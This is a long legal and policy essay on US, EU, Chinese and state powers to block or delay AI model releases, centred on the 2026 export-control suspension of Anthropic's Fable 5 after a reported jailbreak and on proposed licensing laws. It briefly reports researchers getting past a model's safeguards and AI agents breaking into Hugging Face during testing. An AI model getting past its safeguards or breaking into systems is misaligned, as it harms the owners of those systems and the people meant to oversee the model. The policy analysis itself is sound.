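A criminal law must also be clear enough for people to know what it forbids. Defense Distributed objected that New Jersey's law was unclear because it covered files that "may be used" to make a gun, and a file that one programmer can use may be useless to another. Krause rejected this because the law applied only to particular kinds of digital model and made guilt depend on a factual question that a jury could answer. A ban on publishing "dangerous AI" would be much more vulnerable to this objection than one that specified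 a test and a score.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks the executive branch already has too much discretion. It argues that developing, deploying and using AI involve many kinds of expression that the First Amendment protects. But the executive can pull a model from the market without publishing its reasons, meeting a set threshold or offering an appeal. A president could therefore punish a company for a model he considered "too woke" and give safety as the reason.

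This danger is real, and Bernstein's case supports the concern about discretion, since the judges objected that officials could refuse him a licence under vague standards, with no deadline and no proper review by a court. But Cato overstates the problem when it claims that secrecy leaves a company with no way to turn to the courts. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), an appeals court held that a Chinese-owned company had a right to see and answer the unclassified evidence behind the president's order to give up its wind farms near a navy site. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that a New York official could not pressure insurers into cutting ties with a gun-rights group because of its views.

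Those cases leave companies with the practical difficulty of proving motive. Federal export control law exempts most decisions from ordinary court review, so a developer generally needs a constitutional claim. To show that the real reason for a decision was its model's politics, it needs evidence that is hidden when the decision is secret. Cato's free-speech premise is also broader than the case law. A restriction on AI isn't always a restriction on speech, even though people use AI to express themselves. Similarly, a power station doesn't have First Amendment rights just because authors need electricity.

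### The European Union and China

The AI Act gives European developers something like an immunity from national restrictions. Under its first recital, member states may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly allows it. If an app meets the EU's rules, France can't block it merely because French officials would prefer stricter ones. France might still try to block it on national security grounds, since the Act leaves national security to the member states. Providers of the most capable models must notify the European Commission, but they don't need its approval before a launch.

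In the EU, national authorities can act against an AI system that meets every legal requirement but still endangers people, and the European Commission can order a provider to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. Developers can challenge these measures in court under the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects expression, property and the freedom to run a business. European judges mainly ask whether a measure is proportionate to its aim.

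In China, a company must register a generative AI service before offering it to the public if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Under rules in force since August 2023, the company must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. In practice this applies to most public chatbots. The rules don't apply to a model that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in mainland China. Because they concern services, they don't clearly cover a developer that only posts weights, but someone who builds a public chatbot on those weights has to register it. Chinese courts don't strike down laws for violating the constitution, so a company that the authorities refuse can't bring a lawsuit like those xAI has brought.

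### A ban on publishing weights

Suppose Congress forbids anyone to publish the weights of a model that can complete a certain simulated cyberattack at least half the time, but still lets developers sell access to it. The government runs the attack 20 times with the newest model from Tarn, a developer based in Montana, and the model succeeds 12 times. Tarn expects to earn $1.2 billion by selling access and had hoped to earn another $300 million by helping companies run the published weights.

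Montana's act does not protect Tarn from a ban passed by Congress. If a Montana county had passed the ban, the act would probably defeat it, assuming that publishing counts as use. If the state legislature had passed it, the ban would normally override the act because it is newer, and Tarn would have to persuade a court that the state constitution itself protects computing.

The takings claim would almost certainly fail. Tarn would lose 20% of its expected income. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), a Los Angeles ban on brickmaking cut the value of a brickyard from $800,000 to $60,000, and the Supreme Court still found no taking.

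A court that followed Krause might decide that the First Amendment doesn't cover the weights, and the ban would then easily survive a free speech challenge. Under *Corley*, a court might accept that the weights are covered but apply intermediate scrutiny, since the ban depends on what the model can do and not on any opinion it expresses. Preventing cyberattacks is an important aim, and Tarn could still publish its training code and research, while anyone could still pay to use the model. Tarn's best argument would be that an equally capable Chinese model is already online, so the ban burdens American publishers and stops hardly any attacks. The government would answer that the ban also covers later models that nobody has matched yet. The government has the better case, particularly because judges tend to defer to it on national security, but Tarn could win if the evidence that the ban prevents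 attacks were weak.

If Congress had instead banned the weights of models that produce "extremist" answers, the law would depend on the content of speech. Courts would probably apply strict scrutiny, and the ban would probably fail.

Tarn has a better chance of challenging the test result. A model with a true success rate of 45%, which is below the threshold, would still succeed in 12 or more of 20 attempts about 13% of the time. Due process should let Tarn see how the government ran the test and ask for a larger one. If the new test confirms the result, Tarn has to keep the weights private.

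Congress can't punish Tarn for publishing its model in March, before the ban, because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws. Congress could probably order Tarn to take the model down, though copies would remain.

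## What powers do governments have to stop or delay a release?

Congress hasn't banned publishing model weights or passed any law that lets an official veto a new AI model. But the US government has broad powers over exports, and on 12 June 2026 it used them to restrict Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that evening, about nine hours after officials gave it a deadline.

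### The June suspension

Anthropic released the two models on Tuesday 9 June. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source close to the company as saying that Anthropic had told the government about the date several times and nobody had objected. On Thursday evening Amazon told officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called senior officials that night or the next morning.

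Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government then called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat it did not explain. A Commerce Department letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m. barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to either model without a licence, whether they were abroad, in the United States or on its own staff. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. Fable's users lost access by about 10 p.m.

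The letter still allowed Americans to use the models, but Anthropic shut everyone out because it could not reliably check nationality in real time and mistakes could have been expensive. US export law allows civil fines of more than $300,000 for a single violation, even an accidental one. If Anthropic had asked a million users to confirm that they were American and 1% had lied, it could in theory have faced 10,000 violations and over $3 billion in fines. Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose. Anthropic could perhaps have kept Mythos 5 running for a few American organisations that could check their own staff.

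On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The list had over 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the letter.

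*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three conditions that Anthropic had to agree to, based on a letter seen by Reuters. The company must look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or if circumstances change. The second ground is so broad that Anthropic could face new controls even if it keeps its commitments.

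Anthropic also promised to give government evaluators expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It promised that its own engineers would work alongside the evaluators and that it would set aside computing power for government research.

### Three accounts of the motive

Anthropic described the jailbreak as little more than asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix any flaws. It said that the flaws were minor and already known, and that on 12 June the government had given it only verbal evidence. It argued that no frontier developer could release anything if governments recalled models over findings like this. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report, and said that the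 researchers had asked the kind of questions that ordinary defenders ask. Anthropic's later tests, in which weaker models found the same flaws, support her view, although published tests by someone other than Anthropic would help.

Officials gave a different account. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable and that Dario Amodei had refused to fix it. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI* reports that a senior White House official called the controls "a last resort" after hours of begging Anthropic to cooperate. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company never refused to fix anything and hadn't seen any details. Nobody seems to dispute that officials wanted Fable 5 offline on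 Friday and that Anthropic kept it running until the letter came.

Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported a third account. A person familiar with the matter said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials never raised this in their talks about the jailbreak and the controls.

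The suspicion about China would explain why the letter covered Mythos 5, which came without the cyber safeguards that a jailbreak would have to get past. It would also explain why the letter restricted foreigners, even though an American criminal could use a jailbreak just as well. But officials may have included Mythos 5 because it shares an underlying model with Fable 5, and they may have chosen export law because it was the fastest tool they had. One anonymous source isn't enough to establish which explanation is right.

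### When does using a model count as an export?

American export rules cover technical knowledge as well as goods. If someone in the United States releases controlled technology to a foreign national, the release counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. For example, if an Indian engineer on a work visa opens a file of controlled chip designs in San Francisco, her employer is treated as having exported the designs to India. This would not apply if she had a green card, because permanent residents don't count as foreign nationals under the rules.

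A foreign employee who works directly with a controlled model's weights is in much the same position as this engineer. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the weights the cleanest fit for export controls but points out that controlling them could bar some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

Ordinary users never receive the weights, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reasons to doubt that their access counts as an export. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and the Commerce Department said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology isn't a release. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

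The government could answer that a foreign company can use a model's answers for distillation, so access gradually gives the technology away. The same essay counters this well by pointing out that the deemed-export rule exempts object code, even though a skilled engineer can work back from it to the source code. If that possibility doesn't make object code a release, it is hard to see why distillation should make a chatbot's answers one.

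Rozenshtein suggests the government could also argue that an individual answer can itself be controlled technology. A working exploit for a power grid might qualify, but a translated restaurant menu wouldn't. To justify stopping both, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't keep the exploits from foreign users, which the two sides disputed. He also notes that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, presumably because its members thought existing law didn't already cover it.

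The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. But it restricted foreigners from all countries and named no military use, which didn't help the government's case. It also cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

An export attorney quoted in Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* finds the government's case persuasive, because a cautious official would stop a dangerous transfer first and argue about the technical details later. That is a good reason to act quickly, but it assumes that access counts as a transfer. Commerce would have had a plausible case in court, though probably not the stronger one.

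### Notice, courts and published weights

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for something. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Commerce has fairly regularly sent such letters to stop companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, but had never sent one this broad. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. It also warns that a business can break the rules without noticing, for example if its sales software passes a foreign employee's question to a controlled model.

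Anthropic complied and negotiated. It could instead have applied for licences, which Commerce must normally decide on within 90 days, or appealed within the department. Because export law bars most ordinary court review, a lawsuit would have needed a constitutional claim or an argument that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

One of its customers, the American company Legion LegalTech, did sue, asking a federal court in Washington on 23 June to cancel the directive (The Next Web, 2026). It dropped the case after Commerce lifted the controls, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. No judge therefore ruled on whether access to a model is an export, and Commerce can use the same theory again. A control that lasts only a few weeks is likely to end before a court decides whether it was legal.

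Published weights are mostly exempt from the export rules, which don't apply to software or technology that the public can get without restrictions on passing it on. The exemption is less certain for weights released under a licence such as Llama's, which limits what recipients may do. Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might have claimed the exemption for Fable 5 because so many people used it. That argument seems weak, since Anthropic had distributed access to the model, not the model itself.

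Commerce claims the power to stop a Canadian from using a filtered model on Anthropic's servers, even though the exemption would probably have let the same Canadian legally download the unfiltered model if Anthropic had published the weights. Commerce might try to send a letter just before publication, while the weights are still secret. No court seems to have decided whether the exemption would protect the developer then.

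In January 2025 a Biden administration rule added the weights of advanced closed models to the list of controlled technologies, but in May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said stifled innovation. With a published rule for all developers, Anthropic would at least have known what to expect.

### The order of 2 June

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that took a much gentler approach. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, the order gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models cross that threshold and become "covered frontier models".

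The order calls for a framework that lets the developer of a covered model give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The government must protect the developer's secrets during that time. The developer may also work with officials to choose the trusted partners, who include operators of critical infrastructure such as rural hospitals and local utilities. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) stresses that providing this early access is voluntary. The order includes no approval step for public releases and no penalty for developers who don't take part.

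The order also states that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The R Street Institute argues that the Fable directive is the preclearance regime the order disclaimed, with less process than the voluntary framework. That criticism is fair in practice, but the directive is legally compatible with the order. The clause limits only what officials may read into the order and doesn't remove powers Commerce already has under export law.

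Suppose Tarn finishes a model on 1 March, and the NSA finds that it passes the threshold. If Tarn takes part in the framework, it might give access only to the government until 31 March, then to trusted partners until the end of April, and then to the public. If Tarn declines, it can release the model on 2 March. But Levi and colleagues expect that companies that stay out may find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners. Because the test is classified, outsiders can't check whether the NSA applies the same threshold to Tarn as to its competitors.

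OpenAI was soon in a similar position with GPT-5.6. In late June it limited the model to vetted partners at the government's request and delayed the full public launch. Sobhan reports that Sam Altman wrote, "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal." The classified test wasn't due until August, so the request probably didn't depend on a finding that GPT-5.6 was a covered model.

OpenAI could have refused to delay, since no published order required it to. But it had just seen what happened to a competitor that kept its model online against officials' wishes. An administration official had also told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration, so that the government could first check that its own defences were strong enough. Another person familiar with the events called this arrangement "a de-facto licensing regime" because companies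 wouldn't dare to defy the White House. One letter and one request fall short of a licensing regime, but they are enough to change how a careful company plans its next release.

### The accord and the task force

After the summer's break-ins by AI agents, the administration asked the developers for promises. On 29 September the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business signed a one-page accord at the White House. They agreed to use internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and board reviews to check that their models behave as intended, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The standards are voluntary, though Trump called them "morally binding". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving them legal force.

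CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) relays the White House's account of what each company will do. By 31 December, each will form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it plans to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards, and an independent committee of its board will "aim" to have met to review compliance. None of these steps gives the government a veto over a release. An auditor who found a serious problem could tell the board, which already has the power to stop a release.

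Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who directs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff.

*White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for recommending how the government should handle AI. If the period runs from that day, it ends on 12 February 2027. The force also asked the president's science advisers for a report on risks to cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, risks from biological and other dual-use applications, and risks from models that people fail to control. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts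 work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

The force mainly coordinates and advises, but its leaders have powers through their own agencies. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, can investigate companies and sue them for deceiving customers. In The Information's interview *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*, Michael vowed to use a range of executive tools, including export controls, against AI companies that don't cooperate with the government.

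### Permission without rules

Michael's threat makes it harder to call the administration's framework voluntary. A developer that could lose its foreign customers overnight for refusing early access may agree to almost any request. The Cato Institute calls this jawboning, using threats to get a concession that the government has no clear legal power to demand. Cato also complains that no agency is responsible for judging whether companies keep their promises, and that no threshold defines a breach.

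This criticism is separate from the question of whether a government should be able to stop a release at all. Anthropic thinks it should, but through a process that Congress has written into law and that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set standards. (Whether they should amount to a licence is a further question.)

The administration has answered some of these concerns. Sacks denied that the controls were related to the Pentagon's earlier dispute with Anthropic. He said the problem should be easy to resolve, and it was resolved in less than three weeks. In an interview reported by MeriTalk, Kupor said developers bear much of the responsibility for releasing safe products, and pointed to existing product liability and corporate responsibility laws. He wants outside auditors to report to company boards, and the government to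 be able to verify the results, because officials won't "sit around and wait" for companies to vouch for themselves. He also argued that a broad slowdown wouldn't stop other countries from advancing.

Kupor makes a good case for checking what companies claim, but he doesn't answer the complaint about discretion, because a developer still can't look up which test result or refusal to cooperate would lead to export controls. The need for speed is a stronger defence of Commerce's action in June, since a serious jailbreak can spread in hours and Congress takes months or years to pass a law. But it only explains why Commerce acted before hearing from Anthropic in full. Commerce could have published its reasons and a threshold afterwards, with the sensitive details removed. Just Security asked for such public guidance within days of the letter.

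Unclear rules also harm safety. If a developer thinks that admitting to a jailbreak could take its best model off the market for weeks, it has reason to look less hard for jailbreaks and to report fewer of them. Lutnick's conditions require Anthropic to report malicious activity, and the Super Intelligence Force wants every developer to report incidents. These reports would probably be more candid if developers knew what the government would do with them.

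### Other governments' powers

The European Union, China and several American states have passed laws that apply to every company of a given kind. The table compares their powers with the federal government's.

| Power | Who decides | Test | Speed | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Commerce Department | National security; no published threshold for AI models | Immediate | Within the department; narrow court review |
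| US order of 2 June | The NSA decides whether a model is covered; the developer decides whether to share it | Classified test of cyber abilities | Up to 30 days of early access | The developer can decline |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Breach of the Act, or a serious risk across the EU | Normally at least 10 working days to respond | EU courts |
| California's SB 53 | A judge, if the attorney general sues | Whether the developer published and followed its safety plans and reported incidents | After a violation | State courts |
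| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California | Much as in California | After a violation | State courts |
| Illinois' law on AI therapy | The state's professional regulator | Whether AI is providing therapy | After an investigation and hearing | State courts |
| China's rules on public AI services | Cyberspace authorities | Security assessment, including political content | Before launch; often takes months | Review by the agency or a lawsuit against it, with poor prospects |

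The European Commission has had power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself and hire independent experts to help. If the tests raise serious and substantiated concern about a risk across the EU, it can request that the developer reduce the risk. Where necessary, it can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores one of these requests faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

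A developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, unless the matter is too urgent to wait. If the Commission had had these powers on 12 June and had followed the normal timetable with Fable 5, Anthropic could have argued its case until 26 June, the day Lutnick partly lifted the American controls. The European process would have caused much less disruption if there was no real danger, but it would have been much slower to address a real one. A developer can also offer commitments that the Commission can make binding, an arrangement similar to the deal Anthropic reached with Lutnick. The difference is that a European developer can challenge the Commission's decision in court, though it must usually obey in the meantime unless the court suspends the decision.

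The Commission's powers are mostly useful after a launch. Before a launch, a developer only has to notify the Commission, within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a set amount of training computation.

California's SB 53 gives the state even less control over the timing of a release. Before or when a large developer deploys a new frontier model, it must publish a report summarising its assessment of catastrophic risks. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the authorities within 24 hours instead of the usual 15 days. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. A developer with billions in revenue could afford that and would probably care more about the bad publicity.

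New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so the attorney general could have gone to court over the danger of a model itself. Legislators later dropped the ban in a deal with the governor, which means Tarn could publish an honest report that its model is risky and release the model the same day.

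A 2025 Illinois law restricts a use of AI rather than a type of model. It bars companies from offering therapy through AI in the state unless a licensed professional provides it, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Companies can still offer the same model there for other uses, such as writing software or answering homework questions. This approach works for harm from one kind of service, but it would do little about hacking, since criminals don't offer a service that a regulator can inspect.

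Courts may strike down some of these state laws. The Justice Department announced its own AI task force on 5 November, and Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that it takes over the work of a group formed in January to challenge state AI laws in court. If the task force succeeds before Congress passes a federal law, developers will have fewer published rules to follow, but Commerce will still have the power to send letters.

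China is the only government in the table that requires companies to go through an official process before they launch a public AI service. Companies prepare the security assessment using a national technical standard. They sample the model's answers to at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set that it should answer. The standard's list of risks includes discrimination, breaches of privacy, and content that undermines state power or national unity.

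A Chinese chatbot could therefore fail for discussing a banned political movement, yet pass even if it is excellent at hacking computers. Chinese officials can already hold back a launch, so China could add a test of hacking ability to the same process. In the United States, the NSA's test measures hacking, the more dangerous ability, but under the framework around that test, the developer decides whether to release the model.

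## Should releasing a powerful model require a licence?

American developers may release a model unless an official finds a legal way to stop them. A licensing law would make them get permission first. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed licensing general-purpose models like GPT-4 in 2023, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called their plan "a strong and positive step", but Congress didn't adopt it. A threshold fixed at GPT-4's level would now cover many models that anyone can download.

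### What a licence has to settle

A licensing law has to define which models it covers. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, if the developer also earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on research, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic wants tougher AI rules, new safety framework seeks stronger government oversight*. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training, so it knows early whether the rules will apply. But distillation can put much of a large model's skill into a small one that falls below the threshold.

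A test of what the model can do avoids that problem, but if the test is secret, developers have to guess whether they will pass. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) suggests publishing a rough screen and keeping the detailed hacking tests secret. Similarly, American export rules for encryption have long published the key length at which controls begin, while officials kept their methods of assessment classified.

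The law also has to specify which step needs permission. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so a licence that applied only to public releases wouldn't have prevented the attack. Breakthrough Journal, which is sceptical of the more extreme warnings about AI, argues that every high-profile incident has involved models in training or testing. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups drew a different conclusion from the same incidents and, in a letter to the Senate, asked for independent evaluation before a company uses a model internally as well as before it releases one.

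Regulators of medicines, aircraft and nuclear reactors already have a checkpoint before the final one. The table shows the American rules, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) enforce.

| | Medicines | Aircraft | Reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | Before trials on people | Before test flights | Before construction |
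| Who tests | The manufacturer; the FDA checks the data | The manufacturer; the FAA supervises and delegates some checks to the company's own staff | The applicant analyses the risks; NRC staff review the analysis |
| What the applicant must show | The drug is safe and effective for its stated use | The design meets detailed safety rules | Reasonable assurance that the public is protected |
| Length of review | Usually 6 to 12 months | Often 5 to 9 years for a new type, alongside development | Often years; a 2025 presidential order asks for 18 months at most |
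| If the agency is silent | No sales, but a trial can start after 30 days | No commercial flights | No construction or operation |
| Final appeal | Federal courts | Federal courts | Federal courts |

Under a 1938 US law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. In September 1960 the company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept asking for better evidence, and each new submission restarted the 60 days. She was still asking in late 1961, when doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. Congress ended automatic approval in 1962. It also tightened the rules for trials, because Merrell had already given the drug to more than 1,000 American doctors to try on their patients.

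A licensing law also has to assign the burden of proof. Suppose government tests can't establish whether Tarn's new model would help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. Tarn must keep the model in-house if it has to show that the model is safe, but can release it if the government has to show that it is dangerous. Inconclusive results will be common with such a new technology, so the burden of proof could decide many cases.

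A duty to prove that a model is safe might amount to a ban if taken literally. Semafor's *View* doubts that anyone can certify this, since people use AI in every industry and safety tests depend on knowledge from past mistakes. It compares today's models to aeroplanes in the 1920s, which became safe only after decades of science and regulation. A more workable licence would depend on whether the developer has the safeguards that the law requires for the model's abilities.

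Appeals would have to be much faster than they are for drugs or reactors. A lawsuit can easily take a year, and by then the developer will probably have replaced the model in dispute.

### The current proposals

The American AI Security Act comes closest to a licence. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before releasing it or deploying a substantially modified version. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to check the model for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations.

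If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead anyway. The bill has the same default as the 1938 drug law, and its longest deadline is also 60 days. An agency with too few reviewers would let models through without finishing its reviews. Gottheimer wants the government to do the reviews because he thinks outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances.

Anthropic's draft bill, which the company has shared privately with members of Congress, is much more protective of developers. It would require them to test their models, publish safety plans and undergo regular reviews by registered outside evaluators. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion of damage. Only risks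 from biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over the model would count.

The law requires audits and disclosure, but a developer that has done its tests doesn't need anyone's permission to release a model. Only the Commerce Department could block or suspend a model in an emergency, and it would need an order from a federal judge in Washington. It would apparently have needed such an order to take Fable 5 offline in June.

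Dario Amodei went further in an essay on 30 November. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), he proposed mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, and independent tests, with the government able to block models deemed unsafe. He also suggested making developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. These are principles for a law, and they do not specify whether a developer would have to wait for the government's decision.

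In September, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including "pre-deployment evaluation gates" (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). These gates would be a licensing requirement if an official had to approve each release, but only a testing requirement if the developer could release the model after running the required tests. OpenAI already has gates of the second kind. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before release.

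*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a November 2026 document with no named author, would give federal agencies six months to define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The agencies would model these on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. Federal examiners would work inside AI companies with full access to models and facilities.

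The framework doesn't let examiners refuse a release, so for civilian models it is a system of standards and inspection. For high-risk military and intelligence uses, it adds independent tests before deployment and civil liability for companies that knowingly hide serious risks. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published in Just Security, that the law can constrain development and deployment in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. A licence would depend on that kind of verification, but so would a system of audits without licences.

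Other members of Congress want to intervene at different points:

- Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants independent audits to verify that developers meet federal safeguards before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.
- Hawley and Blumenthal's newer bill would make developers take part in a federal safety evaluation before a model enters commerce, as Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes.
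- The AI Kill Switch Act, which Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) sets out, would let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.
- The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would require outside audits and, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a public register of developers and incident reports within 72 hours.
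- Bernie Sanders's bill would suspend advanced AI work until a new federal department set safety requirements, and would permanently ban superintelligence, reports TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

The Kill Switch Act can't work as a release licence because it covers only systems that earned at least $500 million in the previous year, and a new model has earned nothing when it is released. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill.

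| Proposal | Does a release need permission? | What it mainly is |
|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | Yes, unless the government misses its deadline | Licence with a time limit |
| Amodei's November outline | Unclear, but the government could block | Tests with a veto |
| Anthropic's draft bill | No; a judge can block | Audits and disclosure |
| OpenAI's September request | Depends on who controls the gates | Required tests |
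| Cantwell's framework | Depends on what follows a failed audit | Audits |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | No | Inspection, plus liability for defence AI |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No | Emergency shutdown |
| FRONTIER Act | No | Audits and disclosure |

### The case for permission in advance

The best argument for a licence is that some harms are irreversible. The Common Dreams opinion piece that called for postponing Anthropic's stock market listing concludes that the government has to act before the harm, because compensation is no use after the worst catastrophes.

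The piece also says the licence should require independent evaluators to test a model before deployment. Officials could pause training or deployment, even if the developer still had to pay for computing it had reserved. The developer would need insurance and compensation funds in proportion to the harm the model could plausibly cause. Executives who overrode safety findings would be personally liable, and their company couldn't cover the cost.

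The argument is strongest for published weights. Nobody can recall them, so revoking a licence a month after publication would achieve almost nothing.

According to the piece, licensing made the pharmaceutical, aviation and nuclear industries safer without destroying them. This is right about medicines and aircraft, but the nuclear case is more mixed. Only one new American power reactor entered service between 1997 and 2022, though high costs and weak demand also held the industry back. A regulator is usually blamed for an accident at a plant it approved, but seldom for the pollution from a coal plant that kept running because nobody built a reactor. An AI licensing agency would have the same reason to be too cautious.

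### The cost of delay

Suppose a government review would catch 40% of the releases that would otherwise cause $100 billion of harm, and would delay each release by 30 days. If a day's delay costs the developer and its customers $10 million, each review costs them $300 million.

If a release has a 0.5% chance of causing such harm, the review prevents $200 million of harm on average (0.5% × 40% × $100 billion), which is less than the review costs. If the chance is 1%, it prevents $400 million and is worth having. The benefit equals the cost at 0.75%. The next table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time.

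| Change | Cost of the review | Chance of disaster at which it breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| None | $300 million | 0.75% |
| The review takes 60 days | $600 million | 1.5% |
| One safe model in ten waits another 60 days | $360 million | 0.9% |
| For 20 of the 30 days, the developer would have held the model back anyway | $100 million | 0.25% |
| Reviewers catch only 10% of dangerous releases | $300 million | 3% |
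| The disaster would cost $1 trillion | $300 million | 0.075% |

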